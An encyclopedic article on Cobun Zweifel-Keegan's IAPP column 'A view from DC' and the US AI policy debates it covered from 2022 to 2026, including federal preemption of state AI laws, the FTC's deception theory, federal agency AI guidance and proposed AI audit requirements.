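# Cobun Zweifel-Keegan's column "A view from DC" on US AI policy, 2022 to 2026

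## The column and its move from privacy to AI

"A view from DC" is a weekly opinion column on US technology policy. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan writes it from Washington for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The IAPP is a membership body that trains and certifies people who work in privacy and, more recently, in AI governance. AI governance means the people, policies and processes an organisation uses to keep its AI systems within legal and ethical limits. The column began in March 2022 as a digest of privacy news. By 2026, many columns were almost entirely about AI bills, executive orders and state AI laws.

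### The author, his readers and the format

Zweifel-Keegan is a privacy lawyer. He was a research fellow at IAPP in 2016 and 2017, and moved to BBB National Programs in 2017, according to Duball's *Volunteer Spotlight*. There he advised programmes that hold companies to privacy standards they chose to join, such as Privacy Shield, a framework for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. IAPP (2022) announced his appointment as managing director in Washington that February, to keep members informed about government and engaged with it. According to the association's profile page, *Cobun Zweifel-Keegan*, he became interested in privacy when he realised that his first name, which comes from a creek in West Virginia, made him easy to track online.

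The column goes out in two free IAPP newsletters, the Daily Dashboard and the U.S. Privacy Digest. Its core readers are the lawyers and compliance staff who must apply the rules it describes, and they can claim it towards continuing education credits. The IAPP has broadened its stated mission over the column's life. In 2022 the mission was to "define, promote and improve the privacy profession", and the current mission page adds AI governance and "digital responsibility". Zweifel-Keegan's biography has changed in the same way. The IAPP version describes him as speaking for privacy professionals, and a newer one from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre where he is a fellow, adds AI governance professionals.

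In 2023 an issue usually opened with an essay on one subject, followed by a list headed "Here's what else I'm thinking about" and a diary of hearings and receptions. It ended with an invitation to send "feedback, updates and" a joke item. Zweifel-Keegan has asked for policy dreams, guardrails, late-blooming roses and kumbaya. The issues of January 2025, May 2025 and June 2026 have no list or diary, only a longer essay with sub-headings and the joke invitation.

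IAPP began attaching an editor's note to the column in 2025, apparently between January and May. The note begins "The IAPP is policy neutral" and explains that the association publishes opinion so that members hear a range of views. An older background sheet, hosted by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, describes this neutrality more specifically, stating that IAPP does not advocate or lobby for any position on privacy policy. So members need not read Zweifel-Keegan's judgement of a bill as the association's.

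That separation is weaker than it would be for an outside contributor, because he runs IAPP's Washington office. IAPP also offers a certification in AI governance, and new AI rules presumably create demand for it. When he writes about pending bills, he mostly explains what they contain and assesses their chances. His own leanings show in his word choice, as when he described the White House's goal in June 2026 as "unfettered AI development".

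### Legal background

Three pieces of US law come up in almost every issue. The first is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A 2025 filing by TechFreedom, a technology think tank, quotes a standard definition, under which federal law prevails where the two conflict or where Congress means to regulate a field alone. Lawyers call preemption "express" when a federal statute itself bars states from enforcing certain laws.

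The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, relies largely on one sentence in Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The sentence mentions neither privacy nor AI, but the FTC applies it to both. *FTC Authority Over AI* (Jung, 2025) quotes the line that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books" and lists the agency's powers to investigate, bring cases and make rules.

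The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, meaning one that covers personal data across most of the economy. It has federal rules for particular sectors, such as health, and a growing number of state laws. Iowa's became the sixth in March 2023. Congress keeps trying to pass a federal law, with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in 2022, the American Privacy Rights Act in 2024 and the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round of federal privacy legislation*, Kerry (2026) calls these attempts a ritual of election years.

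### From one line on AI to the lead

Many of the column's web pages show no date, so dates marked "about" are inferred from the events in the issue. The earliest issues, from March 2022, were round-ups called "Heard around DC". For some weeks IAPP used both that name and "A view from DC". Its profile page lists the issue of 29 April 2022 as "Heard around DC", while the newsletter notice for what appears to be the same issue calls it "A view from DC". In mid-May the labels are reversed. By late June IAPP had settled on the present name.

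The *A view from DC* column from about 1 July 2022 followed the Supreme Court's Dobbs ruling, which ended national protection for abortion. Zweifel-Keegan opened with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act and the difficulty of defining a "strong" privacy law, which could mean one with demanding rules, wide scope, real enforcement, or a good fit with other frameworks. He relayed Kerry's list of issues that still divided the negotiators, including limits on data collection and whether individuals could sue. He then turned to reading on Dobbs and data, new federal guidance on health records, and an argument that the FTC should write privacy rules without waiting for Congress. AI appeared in only one line near the end, which pointed to a Wall Street Journal report: "AI hype does not match reality and is due for a reset."

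OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. The line has aged badly, but it was typical of what privacy lawyers were reading that summer. The bill at the top of the July 2022 issue already contained AI rules, which Zweifel-Keegan did not mention. He described them a year later: mandatory impact assessments for algorithms (documented reviews of the harm a system may do), evaluations of their design, and provisions against discrimination. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce them.

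Judging by the titles, the first lead essay about AI was "Should ChatGPT slow down?", which IAPP's newsletter announced as "Slowing generative AI's roll". The issue can be dated to 31 March 2023 because Zweifel-Keegan writes that Italy's data protection authority had opened an investigation into OpenAI "today", and RANE (2023) dates the Italian action to that day. Two days earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

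Zweifel-Keegan gave most of the space to the letter's critics. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that it presented speculative versions of harms that were already hurting people. The linguist Emily Bender saw the danger in concentrated power and damage to the information ecosystem, and doubted that the models' size or apparent intelligence caused it. Turning to his readers' work, Zweifel-Keegan wrote that generative AI raises two kinds of privacy problem, one from personal data in the training set and the other from personal data that users type in. Privacy staff could act on the second at once by determining whether a service keeps users' chat histories separate, whether it trains on them, and what files its plug-ins can access.

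In September 2023, the column led with AI three weeks in a row. The issue of about 8 September covered two Senate AI hearings scheduled for the same hour, and the next issue covered a privacy scholar's testimony at one of them. The third, "White House preps a 'bridge' to AI regulation", of about 22 September, collected hints about the order that President Biden signed that October as Executive Order 14110. Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser, had called it "incredibly comprehensive" and a bridge to regulation that would go as far as existing law allowed. Zweifel-Keegan predicted a wide-ranging order that would extend to the limits of executive power. The issue wrongly credits Biden with Executive Order 13960, on federal agencies' own use of AI, which President Trump signed in 2020.

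### The issues by year

The sample contains 106 issues of the column. IAPP's profile page lists 91 from March 2022 to spring 2024, counting an October 2023 issue that ran only as "Notes". The other 15 come from other IAPP pages, including the topic page *US Federal Privacy*, which lists three titles from 2025, and the news item *Khan*, which lists one under its related stories. The sample is incomplete because it has nothing from the second half of 2024, and a weekly column would have passed 200 issues by December 2026. Where the text of an issue was not available, the subject in the table comes from the title. The years given for issues before 2025 are based partly on the order of the list.

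| Year | Issues | AI subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 35 | None | Weekly round-ups (9); federal privacy bills (7); FTC rulemaking and its case against the data broker Kochava (3); genetic data; anonymous data; privacy notices; data minimisation; children's safety; Elon Musk; political uncertainty; titles that leave the subject open (9) |
| 2023 | 42 | ChatGPT; "zero trust" for privacy and AI; AI law before privacy law; voice cloning; Senate hearings (2); the coming executive order; sector rules for AI; the government-wide AI response; the definition of AI | The FTC (5); children, students and social media (6); uses of personal data, from cars to tax software (10); Congress and the White House (3); international data rules (2); state privacy laws; equal data protection; privacy training; privacy's "50th birthday"; open (2) |
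| 2024, to spring | 14 | AI's "turn" in 2024 | Location data (2); Kochava; government privacy assessments; the word "privacy"; the Kids Online Safety Act; privacy notices; the State of the Union; a data broker bill; privacy "in the skies"; IAPP's summit; sensitive data; Maryland's privacy bill |
| 2025 | 9 | Privacy and AI in the new Congress; a Senate AI hearing; FTC orders that burden AI; the FTC and state AI laws | The FTC's priorities; the FTC and children; the FTC and trans-Atlantic disputes; conflicts over data; the state privacy patchwork |
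| 2026 | 4 | A House AI draft; AI preemption and children's safety; recursive self-improvement | The General Motors privacy settlement |
| Undated | 2 | AI auditors | States' joint use of privacy and consumer protection law |

The column's move to AI was uneven. None of the 2022 titles is about AI. Ten from 2023 are, including six of that year's last eleven, which appeared around the time of the executive order. Only one of the 14 titles from early 2024 names AI, and Zweifel-Keegan was again writing about location data and children. The handful of titles from 2025 and 2026 is too small and haphazard a sample to show what share of the column was about AI. Its AI columns include a June 2026 essay on a House draft, one from December 2025 on whether the FTC can preempt state AI laws, and one, probably from summer 2025, on reopening FTC settlements.

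### Whether privacy law must come first

The September 2023 issue on the executive order also lists other news, including an item that begins, "The foundation of AI efforts should be a comprehensive federal privacy law." This was the view of Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where most privacy bills start. Zweifel-Keegan quotes her concern that lawmakers might lose sight of rules on collecting, transferring and storing data. "It is paramount that we do this before jumping into any AI legislation," she said.

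Her reasoning is that AI systems rely on personal data, both in training and in use. A law that limits what companies may collect and pass on therefore applies to AI developers even before anyone has settled what AI is or which uses are dangerous. The 2022 bill also included rules specifically for AI. Politically, enthusiasm for AI rules might help a stalled privacy bill advance. LaCasse's *US House subcommittee dives into privacy, AI legislative recommendations* describes a House subcommittee hearing on AI that turned mainly into a discussion of privacy law. In July 2024, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee tried to use interest in AI to advance the American Privacy Rights Act, but IAPP reported that the committee was as divided as before.

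In "Could the Senate act on AI before privacy?", of about 9 June 2023, Zweifel-Keegan had already suggested that AI legislation might come first. He described an outline from Senator Josh Hawley that included stiff fines for AI models that collect sensitive data without consent, which would put a privacy rule inside an AI law. He still expected the next version of the House privacy bill to keep an active role for privacy rules in regulating AI.

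Later issues did not continue the argument. By the January 2025 *A view from DC*, McMorris Rodgers had retired and both parties' earlier drafts had been abandoned. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that Republican leaders were "starting over" on privacy and would begin with children. Senator Ted Cruz, the new Commerce chair, named wireless spectrum, AI and energy as priorities and wanted light-touch regulation of AI. Four months later, Zweifel-Keegan's essay on Cruz's AI hearing mentioned comprehensive privacy law in only half a sentence, about a senator who regretted its failure.

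A new federal privacy bill arrived in April 2026, and Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026) analysed it for IAPP members in *SECURE Data Act*. But when Zweifel-Keegan wrote about the White House's plan for an AI law that June, he did not mention the privacy bill. The proposal was to pair the AI law with a package on children's online safety.

Part of the explanation is that Congress dropped the link, and a weekly column follows Congress. The argument also suits some AI problems, such as chatbots that store conversations and software that screens job applicants, better than others. Zweifel-Keegan's column of 4 December 2026 was about recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Limits on collecting personal data would not slow that loop much, so the argument has little bearing on it.

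Zweifel-Keegan held on to a more modest idea from the ChatGPT issue, that new technologies should send the profession back to "fundamental principles of privacy". He also continued to cover privacy as a subject in its own right. Five weeks before the essay on self-improvement, he led with the General Motors settlement over drivers' data. In their 20-minute talk *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, Rice and Zweifel-Keegan allotted seven minutes each to AI and privacy.

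## Who may make AI rules: Congress, the White House and the states

By 2025 many states had AI laws, and Congress had passed no general one. The column's AI coverage turned to whether Washington could block the state laws, and Zweifel-Keegan has followed three ways it might do so. Congress could impose a moratorium, which would bar states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed time without Congress writing rules of its own. The president could direct federal agencies to challenge state laws using existing statutes. Or Congress could pass an AI law whose standards override the states'.

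In a column that IAPP published in about November 2025, he reported a "classic challenge" for anyone who wants to override state rules: "you cannot preempt something with nothing." He used it to explain why a White House set on deregulation was nevertheless drafting an order that called for a federal regulatory framework. Of these methods, the principle fits the moratorium worst.

### The ten-year moratorium

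In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. Zweifel-Keegan analyzed the text for IAPP members, outside the column, in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*. For ten years, no state could enforce a law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", unless the law treated AI the same as other technology doing a comparable job. The moratorium would therefore block the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which singles out "high-risk" AI systems, but not a general ban on hiring discrimination that applies whether a manager or a program makes the choice.

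Nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws, and most of those laws contain some provisions that apply only to automated decisions. He also noted that states would have lost the power to enforce those provisions but could still have enforced the rest. He could not tell what would happen to laws on biometric data, such as Illinois's, or to the dozens of state laws that govern only a state's own use of AI.

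Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, without Democratic votes. But the Byrd rule lets senators remove provisions whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to their policy aims. The drafters had placed the moratorium beside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise its systems with commercial AI. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they seemed to be preparing to argue that a patchwork of state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI and so hinder the government's purchases. He wrote that critics would find this argument contrived.

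The moratorium looked to him like a fallback rather than ordinary preemption, which requires the federal government to commit to a policy of its own. He thought a moratorium might be easier to defend under principles of federalism. Its supporters cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new state taxes on internet access and online sales for an initial three years. He thought the precedent imperfect because taxes on online sales affect interstate commerce more directly than state AI rules do. Still, the 1998 law is a counterexample to the "nothing" principle, because Congress suspended state taxes without putting a federal tax in their place.

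Political opposition defeated the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz made it a condition for states to receive additional federal broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian accepted that version. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, the opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a deal to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt certain state laws, but then abandoned it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision on 1 July 2025.

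The column that IAPP published about ten days later attributes the collapse to one phrase in the compromise, which exempted some state laws only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. In a letter, 130 organisations warned that this could still doom state laws on children's safety. Cruz would not remove the phrase, so Blackburn abandoned the compromise. Her bargaining position followed the same "nothing" principle. Until Congress passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens."

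Zweifel-Keegan sorted congressional Republicans into camps. Cruz and Brett Guthrie, who chair the two commerce committees, backed the moratorium. The "kids-first purists", led by Blackburn, put children's safety before other technology bills. The "would-be guardrail builders", including Representative Jay Obernolte of California, wanted the moratorium to give Congress time to write AI rules. This analysis was useful because the same people were bargaining over the same differences a year later. He also predicted that Blackburn's bills were "much less likely to move forward this term" unless relations were reset.

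### The executive order and the FTC

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, much as Cruz had tried to do by statute. Zweifel-Keegan focused instead on the order's instruction to the FTC to explain when Section 5's ban on deception overrides a state AI law.

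The reasoning behind that instruction runs as follows:

1. Section 5 forbids companies to deceive consumers.
2. Consumers expect an AI system to give truthful answers.
3. Some state laws press developers to alter truthful answers, for example to avoid liability for discriminatory results.
4. A developer that obeys such a law deceives its users, which federal law forbids. Federal law wins a conflict, so the state law gives way.

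In his November column on the draft order, he had already pointed out a problem with the word "truthful". Developers usually aim for accuracy, which is a statistical measure. A model can be 99% accurate within the bounds of its training data and still be "untrue", he wrote, because the data are biased or lack context. Suppose a company adjusts a hiring model that learned from biased records. Its outputs would match the records less closely, but they might better reflect the applicants' real abilities. Whether the company has altered a truthful output depends on whether the FTC measures truth against the records or against those abilities.

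In *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?*, from mid-December 2025, Zweifel-Keegan challenged the claim that state AI laws conflict with the FTC Act, without considering which state laws might qualify. Congress designed the Act to leave room for the states' own consumer protection laws. The FTC can override state law by issuing a formal trade regulation rule, as it did in the 1980s with its Credit Practices Rule, which banned debt collection tactics that some states explicitly allowed. Creditors sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule because the agency had confined it to direct conflicts. But such a rule takes about seven years to make, and the order asked only for a policy statement, a non-binding account of how the agency reads its powers.

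A policy statement can only assert that Section 5 has always preempted certain state laws; it cannot create new preemption. Section 5 is one general sentence, and Zweifel-Keegan expected the government to face "an uphill battle" in court. That might be so even against a state law that literally required deceptive outputs, since a company could obey both laws by telling its users what it had done. The "nothing" principle matters here because the president and the FTC have to find their "something" in a statute that Congress did not mean to displace state law.

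He thought the FTC was stronger as an enforcer. It can bring a deception case against a company at any time, even over an output that state law required, if it shows that the output would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that affects a decision. A developer could then face a federal case for doing what state law requires, even if no court had ruled on preemption. He advised disclosing clearly and leaving the preemption debate to policymakers.

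The order gave the FTC 90 days (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). The agency missed that deadline by more than three months and then, on 1 July 2026, issued only a proposed policy statement. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (Inside Privacy, 2026) explains the FTC's theory that companies have led consumers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that steers its system towards undisclosed aims may be deceiving them. Errors caused by the technology's limits generally raise less concern. In its press release, the FTC described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

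The proposal also includes the way out that Zweifel-Keegan had described in December. In the text reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about its model's aims. The disclosure must be prominent, but if it works, the company can satisfy both Colorado and the FTC, which removes much of the conflict. The federal government could still argue that the state law obstructs federal policy, but it would have to identify a policy more specific than a ban on deception.

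Zweifel-Keegan returned to the subject that July in *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*, calling the theory "novel" and asking again where the standard for truth would come from. He also corrected the FTC's account of Colorado's law. The agency objected to a "broad duty" on AI companies, but the duty applied only where an AI system was a substantial factor in a major decision about matters such as jobs, housing or loans. Colorado had by then repealed that law, as Sequeira (2026) also reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC makes a similar complaint about the replacement, which still holds developers liable for some discriminatory outcomes. Zweifel-Keegan agreed with the agency on one premise, that AI companies' own claims had helped give consumers the wrong idea of how these systems work.

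The Justice Department moved much faster. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the department joined the suit, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement within three days. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement act, which relies mainly on notices. Jung counts this as the task force's first win, but Colorado rewrote the act before any court had decided whether it was lawful, so there was no ruling on preemption.

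In December 2025 Zweifel-Keegan forecast that any effect of the order on compliance would "take a long time to materialize". He was right about the FTC, whose statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026. He was wrong, or at least too cautious, about litigation. Within about five months, companies preparing for Colorado's AI law, the best-known state one, had a lighter law to prepare for, though the federal suit may not have been the only reason. He had partly allowed for this by calling the order partly "self-effectuating", because legislators and executives could cite it as a sign that legal risk around AI was falling. Colorado's retreat fits that description, but Connecticut and Illinois both adopted AI laws in 2026.

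### A federal standard, and the trade with children's safety

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a federal AI law. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) describes it as a four-page document that imposes no obligations and preempts nothing. In it, the administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI Blueprint*, the administration wanted to displace state laws that "impose undue burdens". That wording is close to the phrase that had led Blackburn to withdraw her support from Cruz. Children's safety was one of the framework's seven priorities.

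Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on 4 June. Zweifel-Keegan observed in *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* that the bill, like the state laws it would replace, concentrated on catastrophic risk. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate the models' use and deployment, such as a landlord's use of AI to screen tenants.

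Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed for frontier models, replacing them with federal rules that state attorneys general could help enforce. It listed other laws as simply preempted, apparently with no federal replacement, including California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, objected to this, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". His test is stricter than Zweifel-Keegan's principle, which any federal rule would satisfy, however weak. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry and labour groups also opposed the draft.

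About a week after the draft appeared, Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* described the White House's other plan, which would combine preemption with the children's safety bills that Republicans in both chambers already wanted. The table shows the positions he reported.

| Participant | Aim | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Preemption of state AI rules, in a package both chambers could pass | Would not say which children's bills it supported |
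| Guthrie, House committee chair | AI preemption and a package of children's bills | The package left his committee without bipartisan support |
| House committee Democrats | Changes to that package | Disagreed with Republicans on preemption, parental control and the privacy costs of age checks |
| Cruz, Senate committee chair | The Kids Online Safety Act, a chatbot bill and a social media bill | Poor relations with Blackburn since the moratorium |
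| Blackburn | The Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and age verification | Ruled out "blanket preemption" of AI or child safety laws |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Their own, separate AI framework | A "tepid response" |

Even agreeing on a list of bills would not have settled their contents. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would place a duty of care on online services, while the House bill of the same name relied on parental controls. Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium, was now the White House's negotiating partner. She was also running for governor of Tennessee and stood to gain from a legislative victory and from Trump's endorsement. Zweifel-Keegan wrote that her relations with Cruz were still strained.

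The trade would have only partly met the "nothing" principle. It included rules on children's use of social media, but those do not replace a state law on AI in hiring or on the training of frontier models. The package made sense as an exchange of votes, but its value as regulation depended on what AI standards came with the preemption, and the meetings he described had not settled that.

### The argument for one rule

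The industry's case for preemption is mostly about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. Many state AI laws bind only state agencies, so the 131 may include laws that place no requirements on companies.

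A better argument for uniform rules is that a developer generally sells the same model in every state, so one large state's rules on how to build it can become the rules for everyone, including people who had no vote there. This argument does not depend on the $600 billion figure. It applies much less to a law on how a local employer or hospital uses AI. The Obernolte-Trahan draft distinguished between development and use, which is roughly where the argument weakens.

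Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has not earned the exclusive role it wants. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said of the Obernolte-Trahan draft that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. He argued that the draft would make today's minimum protections the maximum. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote of the executive order that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The best evidence for the states' side is Congress's own record, because preempting state laws while there is no federal law reduces protection.

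### Where things stood in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that deploy AI. The bill came closer to providing a federal rule for each state rule it would displace.

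On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal bill would remain in force. This answers Carson's objection but gives up most of the uniformity industry wanted. It also creates a new dispute over who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Trahan had not released the full revised text by the end of November.

No federal preemption law had passed. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The states kept most of the AI laws they had enacted. California, New York and Illinois had frontier model laws, Colorado had replaced its AI law with a weaker one, and Connecticut's governor had signed a broad AI law although the industry association had asked for a veto.

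Zweifel-Keegan has mostly predicted delay in Congress, and he has mostly been right. In September 2023, he wrote in *The professor and the politicos* that "coordinated legislation" on AI was unlikely that year. This was a safe prediction with three and a half months left. He credited it to Senator Martin Heinrich, who hoped for a package in 2024, but that package did not come either.

In June 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, told Politico "the sooner the better" on AI legislation. Zweifel-Keegan made a riskier forecast, guessing that Schumer would rather wait until after the November elections, when Democrats expected to be in a stronger position. No preemption law passed before the elections, and Democrats won the House. They appear to have won the Senate too, since Zweifel-Keegan's *Everyone is talking about recursive self-improvement* names the Democrat Maggie Hassan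 as the incoming chair of a Senate committee. The delay fits his guess, but Republican divisions and a short legislative calendar could also have caused it.

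## What AI rules examine: uses, models and the speed of development

The Obernolte-Trahan draft separated the development of AI models from their use, and most AI rules deal with one or the other. A rule about use might require an employer to check a hiring program for bias. A rule about models might require a developer to test whether a system could help someone build a weapon, regardless of who uses it. In late 2026, a newer kind of proposal dealt with how fast developers may use AI to build more capable AI. Zweifel-Keegan has written about all three, and his case for the speed proposals is largely a criticism of the rules for models.

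### Federal agencies' own use of AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Zweifel-Keegan covered it that week in IAPP's *All the president's ministers*, and spent much of the column on draft guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for other federal agencies. The draft would require every agency except national security agencies to have a chief AI officer with regular access to its leadership and to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Zweifel-Keegan expected these structures to shape future practice more than the order's rules for the most advanced models.

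The heaviest duties applied to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. A program that helps decide who receives a government benefit, for example, is rights-impacting. The budget office made the guidance binding in March 2024 as memo M-24-10 and later added a memo on buying AI. According to IAPP's *US government builds AI governance through policies, panels and procurement*, a column from about October 2024, the second memo involved agencies' privacy staff early in the purchasing process.

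President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* describes as directing officials to plan for US "global dominance" in AI. In April 2025 the budget office replaced the Biden-era guidance with two memos, M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on procurement, according to Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*. M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI. The table compares M-25-21 with the 2023 draft.

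| Duty in the 2023 draft | AI it covered | In M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before use | Safety or rights | Kept |
| Testing in real-world conditions before use | Safety or rights | Kept as pre-deployment testing |
| Evaluation by an independent reviewer | Safety or rights | Kept, within the impact assessment |
| Continuing monitoring, operator training and human oversight | Safety or rights | Kept |
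| Consulting affected groups | Rights | Replaced by feedback from users and the public |
| Advancing equity and reducing discrimination | Rights | Dropped as separate duties |
| Notifying people whom a decision harms | Rights | Dropped as a separate duty |
| Human review and a remedy | Rights | Kept as remedies or appeals |
| A way to opt out, "where practicable" | Rights | Dropped |

In 2023 Zweifel-Keegan called the draft's requirements a "laundry list" of emerging best practices. Most of them survived under a president who set out to undo the order, which supports his view that they were becoming normal. Those that did not survive mainly concerned discrimination and individual choice. Both versions bind agencies and affect companies only as suppliers to them.

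### The AI Civil Rights Act

In September 2024, Senators Ed Markey and Mazie Hirono proposed similar checks for private companies. Their bill covered AI that affects "consequential actions" in areas such as jobs, housing, health care and policing. It listed three kinds of harm: harm based on a protected characteristic such as race, harm involving force or detention, and infringement of a constitutional right. In *The proposed AI Civil Rights Act would require audits*, Zweifel-Keegan found at least six types of mandatory assessment. Many were outside audits, which companies would have to send to the FTC within 30 days.

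Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and an employer wants to use it. The bill would work like this:

1. The software company and the employer each make a preliminary evaluation of whether harm is plausible. A program that learned from past hiring could mark down applicants of one race, so both would probably say yes.
2. Each then hires an independent auditor, who examines the program's design, its training and its safeguards before anyone uses it.
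3. Every year the employer checks whether the program has harmed anyone. If it finds no harm, it reports that to the FTC.
4. If it does find harm, it hires an independent auditor for a full impact assessment. This covers unequal effects on different groups, the origin of the data and the validity of the model. The employer then has 30 days to send the software company a summary.
5. Every year the software company reviews the assessments from all its customers, checks that they have kept to their contracts and considers changes to the program.

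The developer's yearly review may be the most valuable step, because a single employer may hire too few people to notice a bias that is obvious across 200 employers. But each of those employers could also need its own audit of much the same program before using it.

New York City already requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, but it makes only employers responsible for them. In The Hill's opinion article *For fair hiring in the AI age, regulate AI vendors*, a witness who had testified for an earlier version of the city's law argues that this was a mistake and that lawmakers must also regulate vendors. The Markey bill would cover both employers and vendors. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which helped draft the bill, argues for this broad coverage in *The AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), on the grounds that algorithms often reproduce discrimination because their data reflect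 generations of it.

Zweifel-Keegan saw the bill as an opening bid with a "long path" ahead. As evidence, he wrote that Democratic governors in California, Colorado and Connecticut had "spurned" narrower bills that year. He was wrong about Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis had signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024, with published reservations. The column itself uses that Act as a comparison. The description fits Connecticut, where Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted. California's bill on automated decisions failed in the legislature, so Governor Gavin Newsom never had to decide on it.

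His forecast has held up better. Markey reintroduced the bill in December 2025, according to GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025). Legisletter's *H.R. 6356* (2025) lists referral to committees that month as the House version's latest action.

### Who audits the auditors

In his September 2024 column, Zweifel-Keegan compared AI audits to the old joke that the world rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on "all the way down". If the public cannot trust a company's account of its own system, it needs an auditor, but then someone has to check the auditor, and someone else has to check that check. The Markey bill requires auditors to have no conflict of interest but does not specify who would review their work.

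He suggested two answers from philosophy. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified if it fits a wider system of beliefs. Infinitists accept an endless chain of reasons as long as each link adds some justification. By analogy, a set of audits could be worth having even with no final guarantor. This is reasonable, but auditors can't use it to decide what to test. The VET AI Act, another bill he mentioned, is closer to what they need because it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write specifications for outside evaluators.

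In financial auditing, a public regulator inspects the auditors, which ends the regress of auditors checking auditors. California took a step in that direction in September 2026 with two laws (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety.

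A registry can settle who may audit, but it is still unclear what an audit involves. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or related to algorithmic audits. It concluded that such audits were "poorly defined", which made it hard to verify a claim that a product had been audited. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* adds that capable auditors are scarce and that competition could lower audit quality. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

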